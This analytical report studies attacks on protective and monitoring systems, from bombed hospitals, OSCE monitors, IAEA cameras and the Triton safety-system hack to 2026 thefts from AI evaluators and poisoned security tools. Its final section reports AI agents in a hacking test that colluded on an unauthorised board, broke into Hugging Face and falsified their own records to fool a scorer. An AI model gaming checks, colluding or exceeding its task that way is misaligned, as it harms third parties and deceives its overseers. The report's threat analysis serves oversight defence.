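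An army that bombed hospitals to empty an area could produce results like these, but they are oddly uneven, since two or three attacks should drive people out at least as strongly as one. Chance may explain some of the unevenness. Tarnas and colleagues also had no data on who controlled each area, and they accept that other causes may be involved. An army preparing an offensive may bomb much of an area, including its hospitals, and people may leave because they can see the army coming. The order of events therefore does not show that the hospital attacks caused the fighting or made people leave.

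The study is even weaker evidence about intent. Attacks on health care rose in the same weeks as other fighting, and Tarnas and colleagues conclude from this that the warring parties were not avoiding hospitals. They add that the absence of such a link could have reflected a separate, targeted campaign against health care. Deliberate targeting could therefore have produced either result, so the comparison cannot be used to determine whether it happened. Repeated strikes are better evidence of intent. About a tenth of the attacks had several rounds on the same facility on the same day, and Arbin Hospital was hit in ten rounds on 20 February 2018.

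Schwab, Krause and Massoud (2023) argue in *The bombing of hospitals and local violence dynamics in civil wars*, a study of Syria from 2017 to 2020, that hospital bombing is typically unrelated to the military situation. They see it above all as a highly visible signal that the attacker is victimising civilians. If they are right, terror and punishment are likelier motives in Syria than clearing the way for an offensive.

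State forces are responsible for most attacks on health care, about 81% in 2024 according to MSF, which uses the Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition's figures. But the two Afghan studies and the interviews concern insurgents, and only Tarnas and colleagues studied a war in which governments did most of the bombing. None of the four studies included interviews with the pilots or commanders of a state's armed forces, so the motives of the most destructive attackers are the least well understood.

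### When does an attack pay?

A simple model helps to compare attackers with different motives. An attack pays when

p × B > k + q × C

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, B is the benefit if it does, k is the cost of carrying it out, q is the chance that someone identifies and punishes the attacker, and C is the cost of that punishment to the attacker. The left side is the benefit the attacker can expect on average, and the right side is the expected cost.

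These invented numbers only illustrate how the model works. Suppose the attack has a 60% chance of success (p = 0.6) and a benefit of 10 if it succeeds. The attacker loses 1 by carrying it out and has a 5% chance of a punishment that would mean losing another 50. The expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the expected loss is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5, so the expected net gain is 2.5.

| Situation | Expected benefit | Cost of attacking | Expected punishment | Net result |
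|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 1 | 2.5 | gain of 2.5 |
| Chance of punishment rises to 15% | 6 | 1 | 7.5 | loss of 2.5 |
| Benefit falls to 4 | 2.4 | 1 | 2.5 | loss of 1.1 |
| No chance of punishment | 6 | 1 | 0 | gain of 5 |
| No chance of punishment, and benefit falls to 4 | 2.4 | 1 | 0 | gain of 1.4 |

Deterrence by punishment raises q or C. In this example, the attack is no longer worthwhile once the chance of punishment passes 10%, so even unlikely punishment can deter. Deterrence by denial lowers p or B. Redundancy might cut the benefit from 10 to 4, for instance if a second hospital nearby could take most of the patients.

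The last row is the most worrying because an attacker with nothing to fear from punishment still gains after the benefit has dropped by more than half. The benefit would have to fall below about 1.7 before the attacker would no longer gain. Measures that deter a criminal may therefore be much too weak against a powerful state.

C can include losses that no court imposes. An armed group that destroys a hospital may lose treatment for its own wounded and the goodwill of people nearby. But an attacker can reduce C without hiding. According to MSF South Asia, warring parties used to explain attacks on medical facilities as mistakes, but now argue that the facilities had lost their legal protection. If enough governments accept that argument, identifying the attacker has little effect.

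Decent evidence suggests that some attackers weigh the benefits of an attack against its drawbacks. In *The Logic of Insurgent Electoral Violence*, Condra, Long and colleagues (2017) used declassified records of insurgent activity in Afghanistan that gave the hour of each attack and its location to within metres. They found that insurgents carefully calibrated their violence around elections, and that this violence reduced voting. The study covers elections rather than hospitals, but both can strengthen a government that insurgents want to weaken.

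### Motives for attacking AI oversight

The motive of denying a service also applies well to AI oversight. If a monitor or guardrail fails open, the AI system keeps running without it and someone can misuse the system unseen. If it fails closed, the system stops, so the attacker has taken a rival's product offline, perhaps along with public services that use it.

The motive of removing a witness applies even more closely to attacks on AI oversight, because evaluators and logs exist to produce evidence, whereas hospital staff witness violence only because of where they work and whom they treat. A developer with a bad test result, an employee who has stolen a model, or an AI agent that has done something forbidden might want that evidence gone. Suppressing it temporarily may be enough, for example by delaying an evaluator's report until after a product launch.

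The motive of seizing access also applies well to AI oversight. In the Central African Republic, people told Kostandova and colleagues that clinics run by aid organisations were probably more vulnerable because they had more worth taking. An evaluator with access to several companies' unreleased models is in a similar position. The theft may also be harder to notice, which would lower q in the model, because someone who copies a file leaves the original in place.

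Keeping a second copy of a log somewhere else greatly reduces the benefit of destroying the first, but it also gives a thief a second place to steal from. A defender who adds backups without asking what the attacker wants could make theft easier.

Three other motives partly apply to attacks on AI oversight. An attacker might punish an evaluator for suspected loyalty to a government, much as insurgents accuse aid workers of spying. An evaluator that takes government money or shares its findings with security agencies would be easier to accuse. A hostile state could break into a regulator's systems to show that the regulator cannot protect itself, similar to Islamic State's reasoning about the Taliban. Hackers may attack a well-known safety system for prestige, though this is a weaker incentive than loot is for an unpaid soldier.

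The motive of driving out a population applies poorly to AI oversight because nobody lives around a monitor. Customers might change supplier after a breach, but their lives would not be in danger. Terror also applies poorly, because a bombed hospital frightens everyone who might need it, while most people who use an AI system do not know what monitors it and would not notice if the monitor failed. The exception is threats against individual staff, which can frighten a small organisation very effectively.

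In Sexton's results, insurgents fought aid hardest in districts where control was still disputed. By analogy, attackers would have little reason to bother with an evaluator that everyone ignores or one whose report comes after the decision. An evaluator whose findings could still stop a release is a much more valuable target, especially in the weeks before the decision. The analogy is loose, but it implies that an evaluator needs more protection as its influence grows.

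### Attackers who do not fit the model

Some attackers appear not to calculate at all. A Taliban fighter told Humanitarian Outcomes' researchers that using force against non-Muslims who act against Islam was a duty. We could count the satisfaction of doing one's duty as part of B, but the model would then explain every attack after the event and predict none. A better test is whether such attackers change their behaviour when the likely consequences change, and often they seem to. In May 2013, suicide bombers attacked the Red Cross compound in Jalalabad, Afghanistan. The political scientist Jason Lyall, writing soon afterwards, pointed out that they came at six in the evening, when the Afghan staff would have gone home, and took this as an effort to avoid killing Afghan civilians. Whoever sent the bombers seems to have cared about public opinion, even though the bombers themselves had no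 reason to fear prison.

Badly controlled attackers are harder to deter because the person who benefits from an attack may not be the person punished for it. Lyall offers two explanations for the Jalalabad attack. One is that it was strategic, because frightening off foreign donors would cut the Afghan government's funding. The other is that younger commanders wanted to prove themselves after airstrikes and raids killed many of the experienced insurgent leaders they replaced. The Taliban denied responsibility. At one point Taliban leaders ordered members, in an internal letter, to stop killing aid workers. Humanitarian Outcomes found that aid groups face the most danger when militant factions fight each other.

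The model still works in such cases when applied to whoever decides to attack. Threatening to punish leaders does little if they cannot restrain their followers, or if they ignore attacks to keep their followers happy. The same applies to a government that lets freelance hackers work on its behalf, and to a company whose sales manager pressures an evaluator without telling the board. An AI agent that gets around its monitor to finish a task is an extreme case, because any punishment falls on the developer.

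A crew that bombs a hospital by mistake didn't choose to attack it, so reducing the benefit of hitting hospitals won't deter the crew. Punishment can help only by making crews check more carefully. Someone with a motive may sometimes use another person's mistake. After the Kunduz strike, there were unconfirmed reports that Afghan soldiers had deliberately supplied the wrong coordinates to punish MSF for supposedly helping the Taliban. Similarly, false accusations could lead a developer to cut off an AI evaluator's access in good faith.

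Attackers can also be wrong about the benefit. *The Bombing of Hospitals and Rebel Responses in Civil War* (2025) describes existing research as contradictory on whether attacks on civilians suppress insurgents or make them fight harder. Blanchet and colleagues think attacks on health care probably have tactical and strategic disadvantages for the attackers. If so, some of these attacks fail by the attackers' own standards, and the attackers go ahead because they expect them to work.

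Deterrence depends on the attacker's estimates of p, B, q and C, whether or not they are right. A backup monitor that nobody outside the company knows about will limit the damage from an attack but will not discourage anyone from trying.

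## Have monitors and safety systems outside AI been attacked?

Attackers have also interfered with monitors and safety devices. These are a closer match to AI oversight because they are meant to watch something or stop it, while hospitals and aid convoys, which mainly treat or feed people, resemble it only loosely. The attackers mainly have one of three purposes. Some want to clear the way for a later harm, as a burglar does by cutting an alarm wire. Some want to remove a witness. Others want leverage, which they gain by taking away something the other side needs and setting conditions for its return. There is usually better evidence of what happened than of why.

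### The Triton attack on a petrochemical plant

In 2017 hackers broke into the controllers that shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency. Investigators named the hackers' malware Triton. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attack was the first designed to allow physical damage and deaths if a plant ran in an unsafe condition. E&E News, an energy news service, identified the plant as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea, but *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) noted that no company had identified itself as the victim.

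Such plants have two layers of computer control. The ordinary control system keeps pressures, temperatures and flows where the operators want them. A separate safety system scans for dangerous conditions, usually with no visible effect. If enough of its controllers detect a problem, they shut the process down without waiting for a person.

An ordinary outage costs money, but the plant is at a standstill. When someone secretly disables the safety system, the plant keeps running and nobody knows that the protection has gone. A simplified formula shows the difference:

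accidents per year = D × F

where D is the number of dangerous situations a year that the safety system has to stop, and F is the chance that it fails to stop one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous situation arises once in ten years (D = 0.1) and the system fails once in a thousand times (F = 0.001). The plant can then expect one accident in 10,000 years. With the safety system disabled, F is 1 and the plant can expect an accident every ten years, although its daily operation looks the same. Attackers who also control the ordinary system need not wait, because they can create the dangerous situation themselves. Investigators at Petro Rabigh believed the intruders had got that far. A contractor who worked on the case said the worst outcomes included explosions and a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide gas.

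The first warning came in June 2017, when a safety controller shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. Specialists from its manufacturer, Schneider Electric, found nothing very unusual when they tested it on site and in a laboratory, and the plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems tripped while the engineers' screens again looked normal. This time the investigators searched more widely and found suspicious traffic from the plant's office network to its operational computers, and then the malware, which had compromised at least six controllers.

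Bugs in the attackers' malware caused an anomaly that the safety system's controllers detected, so they put the plant into a safe state, the FBI explains. The shutdown prompted the investigation. If the malware had worked properly, the attackers might have stayed for much longer. They had already been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system, according to Jeffries and colleagues.

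The plant was down for more than a week. DW later reported major industrial damage, but Jeffries and colleagues list only lost production and revenue. After the discovery, the attackers deleted traces of their tools and found ways around new login checks. They also broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded to the incident. An intruder could use an AI company's incident reports in the same way.

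### Who was blamed for Triton?

Investigators at first could not rule out a malicious employee. Suspicion then fell on Iran, a rival of Saudi Arabia, partly because a hacking group linked to Iran had probed the same networks. In October 2018 the security company FireEye, which the plant had hired, said with "high confidence" that the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics in Moscow had supported the intrusion. Part of its evidence was that someone had been reading public reports about Triton from an internet address registered to the institute. According to E&E News, FireEye had no specific evidence that the institute had built the malware itself, and it could not rule out that employees had acted without approval, though it thought this less plausible.

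The US government went further and sanctioned the institute in October 2020, more than three years after the attack, for building the tool that enabled it. In March 2022 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer there. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns Targeting Critical*, he faces two charges that each carry up to 20 years in prison and one that carries up to five. The State Department offered a reward of up to $10 million for information. A week later the US sanctioned Gladkikh and two of the institute's leaders, as the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin's War* (2022) records. Britain also froze the institute's assets.

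Russia's ambassador in Washington called the 2020 sanctions against the research institute illegitimate and said Russia does not conduct offensive operations in cyberspace, according to TASS's *Russian ambassador called US sanctions against Russian research institute illegitimate*. That blanket denial is hard to believe, but the public case against the institute rests partly on evidence that governments have not released, and no trial has tested the indictment.

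Triton is strong evidence that someone tried to make a later harm possible. Tampering with an emergency shutdown system is an unlikely way to make money, and the attackers had no other obvious reason to do it. How far they intended to go is less clear. Britain's statement of reasons, in the Isle of Man Government's *Financial Sanctions* (2022), cites evidence that the shutdown was inadvertent and that the institute was trying to cause "a highly dangerous physical consequence", possibly an explosion. Sources told E&E News that the attackers wanted to keep their access and wait, and that their final goal was unknown. Russia and Saudi Arabia were on good terms in 2017, so an order to blow up a Saudi plant would have been odd. Some observers therefore suspect that the hackers were practising for other targets. The indictment gives this some support, alleging that they researched similar US refineries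 in 2018 and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them.

The sanctions did not stop the group. On the day prosecutors unsealed the indictment, the FBI warned that the institute was still targeting the energy sector worldwide.

Triton is the nearest precedent for an attack on an AI shutdown control. The most useful part of the case is the mistake in June, when specialists who knew the equipment well looked for a fault in it and so missed an intruder. Engineers whose AI monitor keeps crashing could easily do the same. The defenders discovered the attack largely because of bugs in the attackers' code. Without such bugs, a disabled shutdown control would appear to work until someone needed it.

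### Drones, cameras and patrols in Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sent unarmed monitors to Ukraine in 2014. They recorded ceasefire violations in the east, where Ukrainian forces faced Russian-backed armed groups. All 57 OSCE member states, including Russia, had agreed that the monitors should have safe access throughout the country.

The OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine (SMM) faced almost 850 restrictions on its movement in 2020, about 96% of them in areas outside government control (Ukrinform, *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year*, 2021). Fighters at checkpoints gave reasons such as demining, an exercise in the area, security or orders from superiors. They also cited the pandemic, which was doubtless sometimes a real reason.

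The OSCE's *Restrictions to the SMM's Freedom of Movement and Other Impediments* (2021) gives figures for each half of 2021 in eastern Ukraine.

| | January–June 2020 | July–December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 6,926 | 5,112 |
| Restrictions on patrols | 659 | 193 |
| Cases of gunfire aimed at the mission's drones | 50 | 17 |

The mission attributed much of the fall in restrictions to having sent fewer patrols to difficult areas. Monitors recorded 108 restrictions at one checkpoint in the first half of the year, but only three in the second half, when it stayed closed. In the southern part of Donetsk region outside government control, about 61% of patrols still met restrictions. An AI evaluator that counts how often a developer refuses it access could be misled in the same way, because evaluators stop asking for what they know they won't get.

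The mission relied on long-range drones to see where its patrols could not go, especially at night. Jamming, which drowns out the satellite signals a drone uses to navigate, affected 98 of the drones' 141 flights in the second half of 2020. The mission could not say who was responsible, because the source could have been many kilometres away on either side of the front. The gunfire also occurred on both sides, with nine of the 17 cases in government-controlled areas and eight outside them. The OSCE (2021) reported that in June 2021 the mission lost a long-range drone to jamming as it tried to land at its base in government-controlled territory.

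Both armies had reason to jam each other's drones, and this jamming may have affected the monitors' drones unintentionally. It is therefore weak evidence of an attempt to stop the monitoring. The damage to the mission's cameras is also ambiguous. The mission had 27 cameras near the front, and gunfire or projectiles damaged several in June 2020. One near Petrivske stayed out of action for the rest of the year because the mission could not get the security guarantees it needed to replace it.

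The loss of an OSCE drone in Ukraine in October 2018 is stronger evidence. The drone was following seven trucks at night near the Russian border, in territory outside government control, and had spotted an anti-aircraft missile system. About 35 minutes later it lost its satellite signal, tumbled and went silent. The OSCE (2018) judged that something had most likely struck it. Eight local people reported hearing an explosion, but the mission never found any debris. Germany and France said that Russian-backed separatists appeared to have shot it down, according to DW's *An OSCE drone monitoring activity in Ukraine was shot down* (2018). The timing and place suggest that someone did not want the convoy seen. An air defence crew firing at an unknown drone would have left much the same evidence, but the mission had given notice of the flight.

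Restrictions on access to the border also suggest that someone wanted to keep witnesses away. In Luhansk region, fighters turned monitors away on 32 of 55 visits to border areas outside government control. Ukraine and its allies said Russia was sending weapons and troops across that border, which Russia denied. Monitors with free access could have helped settle the dispute. This evidence of intent is circumstantial, but it is the best in the Ukrainian case because the obstruction was persistent and concentrated where the monitors had most to see.

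Russia ended the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine by blocking the renewal of its mandate in March 2022, a month after the full-scale invasion. It could do this alone because the OSCE works by consensus. Around the same time, Russian and Russian-controlled media ran a campaign to discredit the mission while its staff faced intimidation, according to ZMINA's *Had they detained foreign nationals, there would have been a greater outcry* (2026). That April, Russian forces and their local allies detained several of the mission's Ukrainian employees. Courts in the occupied areas later sentenced three of them to 13 or 14 years for treason or spying, though the OSCE says they were only doing their jobs.

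Three Ukrainian men who worked for the OSCE are still in prison. In November 2026 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had moved one of them, Vadym Golda, to a medical prison in its Tambov region (Goncharova, 2026, *Russia reportedly transfers detained Ukrainian OSCE staff member to medical correctional facility*). Two days later, The Insider's *Germany, France and the UK demand Russia release three Ukrainian former OSCE* (2026) reported that the three countries had jointly demanded the men's release. An AI evaluator that relies on local staff may face a similar problem, because they cannot easily leave when a government turns on them.

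### Peacekeepers' cameras in southern Lebanon

UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping force in southern Lebanon, monitors the line between Israel and Lebanon and reports violations by either side. Israeli troops crossed that line in October 2024 to fight Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. UNIFIL said Israeli soldiers deliberately shot out the perimeter cameras at one of its positions on 9 October. The next day, a tank fired at an observation tower at its headquarters, injuring two peacekeepers. On 16 October, peacekeepers near Kfar Kila saw a tank fire at their watchtower, destroying two cameras.

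UNIFIL counted more than 30 incidents that month that injured peacekeepers or damaged UN property. It attributed about 20 to Israeli forces and called seven of those clearly deliberate. It also said that Hezbollah or an allied group had probably fired the rocket that hit its headquarters on 29 October.

Israel denied targeting peacekeepers. It said that Hezbollah was operating close to UN posts and that, before opening fire, its troops had told the peacekeepers to stay in protected spaces. In one case, it said soldiers had shot at an immediate threat about 50 metres from a post. Fighting nearby could explain a stray shell, but it does not explain aimed fire at cameras well.

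There is good evidence that Israeli soldiers destroyed cameras, since trained observers saw some of it happen, but the soldiers' purpose is uncertain. They may have wanted no record of their operations, or feared that Hezbollah could learn their positions from the cameras. They may also have been trying to pressure the UNIFIL peacekeepers, whom Israel had asked to leave posts near the line. The peacekeepers refused, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said publicly that by staying they were serving as human shields for Hezbollah.

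Incidents continued after the ceasefire of November 2024. A year later an Israeli tank fired on peacekeepers on foot, and the army said it had mistaken them for suspects in bad weather. The UN Security Council had already extended UNIFIL's mandate for the last time in August 2025, until 31 December 2026, after Israel and the United States pressed for an end to the mission. As in Ukraine, a diplomatic decision did more to remove the monitors than gunfire.

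### Nuclear inspectors' cameras in Iran

Iran's treatment of nuclear inspectors is the clearest case of leverage, because Iran said what it wanted. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted extra monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. In February 2021, Iran stopped giving the IAEA recordings from the cameras used for the extra monitoring. It said it would keep the recordings for three months, then hand them over if the sanctions had been lifted or erase them if not.

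In June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran began removing 27 of the agency's cameras. Iran said it had accepted these cameras voluntarily and could remove them. More than 40 cameras remained at sites where Iran's basic safeguards agreement required them. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, warned that within weeks the agency would be unable to keep track of important parts of Iran's nuclear programme.

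Whatever Iran's main purpose was, removing the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras also left a gap in the record of its nuclear work. Some of the cameras had recorded workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can later count the centrifuges in a known hall, but they cannot tell how many others a workshop made while it was unmonitored. Iran let the agency reinstall some equipment in 2023, but the gap remained. Logs of an AI company's training runs have the same weakness, because restoring the logging does not recover what happened while it was off.

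Monitoring has since shrunk further. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Iran and the agency agreed that September to resume inspections, but the agreement collapsed within weeks. In November the agency reported that it could no longer account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, last estimated at about 440 kilograms.

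An earlier incident shows how people can come to suspect the monitor. In June 2021 someone sabotaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, destroying one IAEA camera and damaging another. Iran blamed Israel and suggested that the saboteurs might have used the agency's cameras. Grossi rejected the claim about the cameras. When Iran returned the destroyed camera, its storage unit was missing. Iran had a plausible motive for withholding the recordings and also had reason to worry about sabotage, and outsiders could not tell which explained the missing unit. An AI company that wanted to remove an outside evaluator's tools could likewise claim, perhaps correctly, that they were a security risk.

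### Ransomware gangs and backups

Ransomware gangs lock an organisation's data and demand money to unlock it. A victim with a good backup can restore the data and refuse to pay. In a Dutch study based largely on attacks reported to the police, Tom Meurs and colleagues found that victims with usable backups were far less likely to pay. Gangs therefore have a strong reason to destroy backups before demanding payment.

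Security software can block an attack or alert someone while it is under way. US government advisories on the ransomware gangs Play, Black Basta and Medusa all describe tools for disabling it. Play also removed log files, which made it harder to establish what it had done. The British Library reported that the intruders who attacked it in 2023 had destroyed servers to hinder recovery and cover their tracks. A single attack on safeguards can thus help intruders avoid being stopped, hinder recovery and hide what they did. Other attackers have tampered with security scanners and AI guardrail packages to break into systems through them.

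How often this happens is much harder to establish. The advisories describe the methods of particular gangs without giving rates, and most victims never publish an account. Hannah Neprash and colleagues studied 374 ransomware attacks on US health care providers from 2016 to 2021 in a 2022 *JAMA Health Forum* paper. Providers reported restoring their data from backups in only about one in five of the attacks. We can't work out the rate from that figure, because some of the other providers may have had no backups, or may have restored their data without saying so.

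In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94% of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and 57% of those attempts succeeded. Two-thirds of the organisations whose backups were compromised paid to recover their data, compared with about a third of those whose backups survived. Sophos sells protection against such attacks, and its respondents may not have known what the intruders tried, so the 94% is best read as a sign that the practice is common. The difference in payments fits the Dutch findings, though organisations with weak backups may have been weaker in other ways that made them pay.

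## Who has attacked AI evaluators and safety tools so far?

Thieves and AI agents carried out most of the known attacks on AI evaluators and safety tools. The thieves wanted passwords and access to AI models, and the agents were mostly trying to pass a test. A hacking group aligned with China has also tried to spy on people who work on AI policy. No outsider is known to have disabled AI oversight to make a later harm possible, as the Triton hackers apparently meant to do with the safety system at the Saudi plant. But nearly all of the record dates from 2026, and much of it comes from the victims.

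### Theft and probing at METR

METR is a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, sometimes before their release. METR (2026) disclosed that outsiders had attacked its systems twice that year and called both attacks near-misses.

In March someone stole one of METR's API keys. An API key is a code that lets software use an AI model at the key owner's expense, and this one worked only for public models. A METR researcher with no access to sensitive material had left it on a personal server, in an app that AI had largely written. A fault silently switched off the app's login check, so for several days anyone on the internet could get in. METR suspects that the thief was searching newly registered websites for signs of AI tools. If so, the thief may not have known or cared that the key belonged to an evaluator.

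Over three weeks the thief used credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that could have revealed the theft, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key. METR's staff were also used to heavy traffic, because their tests use so much model output. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), for example, estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they used about $400,000 of credits in six days while investigating a single incident, more than twice the thief's daily rate. Tests of unreleased models also produce so many spurious error messages that a few more did not stand out.

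METR has not said what the thief did with the models. Criminals commonly steal such keys to run AI models at someone else's expense, which security researchers call LLM-jacking. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reported more cases in November. An evaluator's key may be especially useful to someone with worse intentions, because a developer expects dangerous requests from an evaluator and might overlook the same requests from a thief.

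The second attack began in early May, when METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They appeared to be after money and may have wanted access to the most advanced AI models. METR then saw them methodically probe its public systems, using AI agents for much of the searching, and try to trick its staff into giving up passwords. This time the attackers probably chose METR for what it holds. Its more sensitive material includes access to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards, and information about how companies train their models and when they plan to release them.

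A criminal with access to a model without safeguards would not need to break any guardrails. A thief who wanted only money could steal that access from an evaluator and sell it to someone who would use it to cause serious harm.

METR was also lucky. Around the same time, it had accidentally left open a way to query unpublished test results. The database should have contained only results from public models, but it also held some sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found the fault and reported it. The attackers had tried the same part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the fault. METR had taken that service offline early in its response, then restored it a few days later without noticing the fault.

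METR believes that nobody took sensitive data in either incident. It hired an outside security firm, which checked METR's findings on the March theft and made its own assessment. METR is probably right, but its access depends on AI companies' trust, so it has a reason to favour a reassuring conclusion. Several of those companies saw its account before publication and asked for minor wording changes. METR has since extended its logging, which suggests that the logs it relied on had gaps.

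The May attackers apparently got nothing, but they still disrupted METR's work. While it investigated, METR turned off nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data. An attack that is noticed and fails might therefore be enough for someone who only wants to delay an evaluation.

### Security tools that stole passwords

Developers of ordinary software also rely on safety tools, and attackers turned several of these against their users in 2026. The first was Trivy, a free program that scans other software for known weaknesses. Many organisations run it automatically whenever they build a new version of a product. *When the Security Scanner Became the Weapon* (Hartman and Johnson, 2026) describes how a hacking group called TeamPCP took over an account at Trivy's maker, Aqua Security. On 19 March the group used the account to replace 76 of the 77 published versions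 of one Trivy component with code that stole passwords and keys from organisations that ran the scanner that day.

TeamPCP used each set of stolen credentials to break into its next target. Within five days it had compromised more than 66 other software packages and a second security scanner, made by Checkmarx. It also defaced 44 of Aqua Security's code repositories. Investigators found a component designed to wipe data on systems in Iran, so theft may not have been the group's only purpose.

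On 24 March TeamPCP attacked LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's software to AI models from more than 100 providers. Its developer, BerriAI, had been checking its code with Trivy, and the poisoned scanner stole the credential that BerriAI used to publish new releases. The hackers then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. BerriAI was compromised because it followed good practice, and Hartman and Johnson write that the organisations that scanned every build were the most exposed across the whole campaign.

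LiteLLM is a natural place for a company to record or limit its use of AI, although it is not primarily a safety tool. It also typically stores a key for every AI provider the company uses. The security company Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud systems it monitors.

PyPI, the public library from which programmers download most Python software, removed the malicious versions two hours and 32 minutes after the first upload. PyPI's *Incident Report* counts more than 119,000 downloads in that time. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the same period, so nearly half of all installations were of a malicious version. Those users had set their systems to fetch the latest release automatically. The number of organisations affected was much smaller than the number of downloads, because automated systems install the same package repeatedly.

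By 25 March, TeamPCP was reportedly working through about 300 gigabytes of stolen credentials and had turned to extortion with another group, LAPSUS$. Mandiant, a security company that investigates breaches, estimated that the campaign had affected over 1,000 online business services and expected the number to reach 5,000 to 10,000.

The closest case to an attack on AI oversight came on 11 May, when an attacker published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, a package that developers use as a guardrail for their AI models. Security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI blocked the package, according to OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. The package's developers found no evidence that anyone had taken users' data through the developers' systems. That finding is little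 evidence about the machines on which users had installed the malicious version, and the developers told those users to treat them as potentially compromised.

A second entry, OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026), attributes the release to TeamPCP and describes it as part of a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The worm stole credentials and used them to infect every other package it could reach. Guardrails-ai was therefore probably one of many victims and not singled out as a safety tool. Neither entry mentions any change to the guardrail's checks.

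PyPI's block on the package also stopped users from installing the safe versions there, so they had to get them from the developers' own code site. A company setting up a new system that week might have gone without the guardrail for a while if it did not know about the alternative.

### Why thieves choose trusted tools

Security and monitoring tools need broad access. A scanner has to read the code it checks, usually on a machine that also stores passwords for publishing that code. A gateway or evaluation service has to connect to AI models, so it stores the keys for them. These tools also run in many places, and organisations often install new versions without checking them because they trust the maker.

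Attacking a shared tool can multiply the benefit without multiplying most of the cost. In the simple model of when an attack is worthwhile, B is the benefit of success and k is the cost of carrying it out. If a shared tool gives access to n victims, each worth b on average, then B = n × b, but the attacker incurs most of k only once. Suppose stolen credentials are worth $100 per victim, an invented figure. Breaking into one victim would hardly be worth the effort, but credentials from 1,000 victims would be worth $100,000. Some of the stolen credentials also give access to other tools, which lowers the cost of the next attack.

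In May 2026, hackers got into a cloud account belonging to Braintrust, a company that helps customers evaluate and monitor their AI systems. This probably gave them access to API keys that customers had stored with the company. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reported one confirmed affected customer and three others with suspicious jumps in their use of AI models. Braintrust asked all customers who had stored keys to replace them. Jaime Blasco, the technology chief of Nudge Security, described evaluation and monitoring tools as "a credential warehouse". His company sells security products, but the attacks on Braintrust and LiteLLM support his description.

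Thefts like these give companies a reason to hesitate before adopting another monitoring tool, because each tool is another place where attackers can steal keys. The thefts do not directly stop anyone from overseeing an AI system.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program by using one particular weakness. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from Wijk and colleagues, whom OpenAI gave access to its records. Two of them work at METR and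 the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any of their tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had reached its answer in a forbidden way, so most of their joint effort went into fooling the scorer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other attempts at the test, which they hoped would show how the scorer worked, and not to find the answers. Some agents also falsified parts of their own activity records, apparently as small trials. The reasoning that the investigators read showed that the agents intended to fool the scorer rather than people.

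The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had reached their answers. They had inferred this from a research paper about the test, and they put enormous effort into defeating the supposed check. The belief led them to attack another company instead of working honestly or giving up.

The threat of failing the test did not deter the agents either. Some thought they had already spoiled their results, so others recruited them for experiments that would probably ruin their runs but produce information for the group. Unlike the suicide bombers in Jalalabad, the agents had no leader whose punishment would have restrained them, although one agent assigned much of the work. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought the research would help all of them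 and were generally inclined to help other agents.

The difficulty of the test clearly contributed. According to OpenAI's own report, cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. An honest agent could not have passed many of these tasks, so on those OpenAI had accidentally rewarded only cheating.

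Successful cheating would have made the models look better at this kind of hacking than they were, whereas a developer trying to get a dangerous model through a safety test would want it to look worse. But an agent that tampers with a scorer to get a high mark in hacking could presumably do the same to get a good mark in safety, if that were the task.

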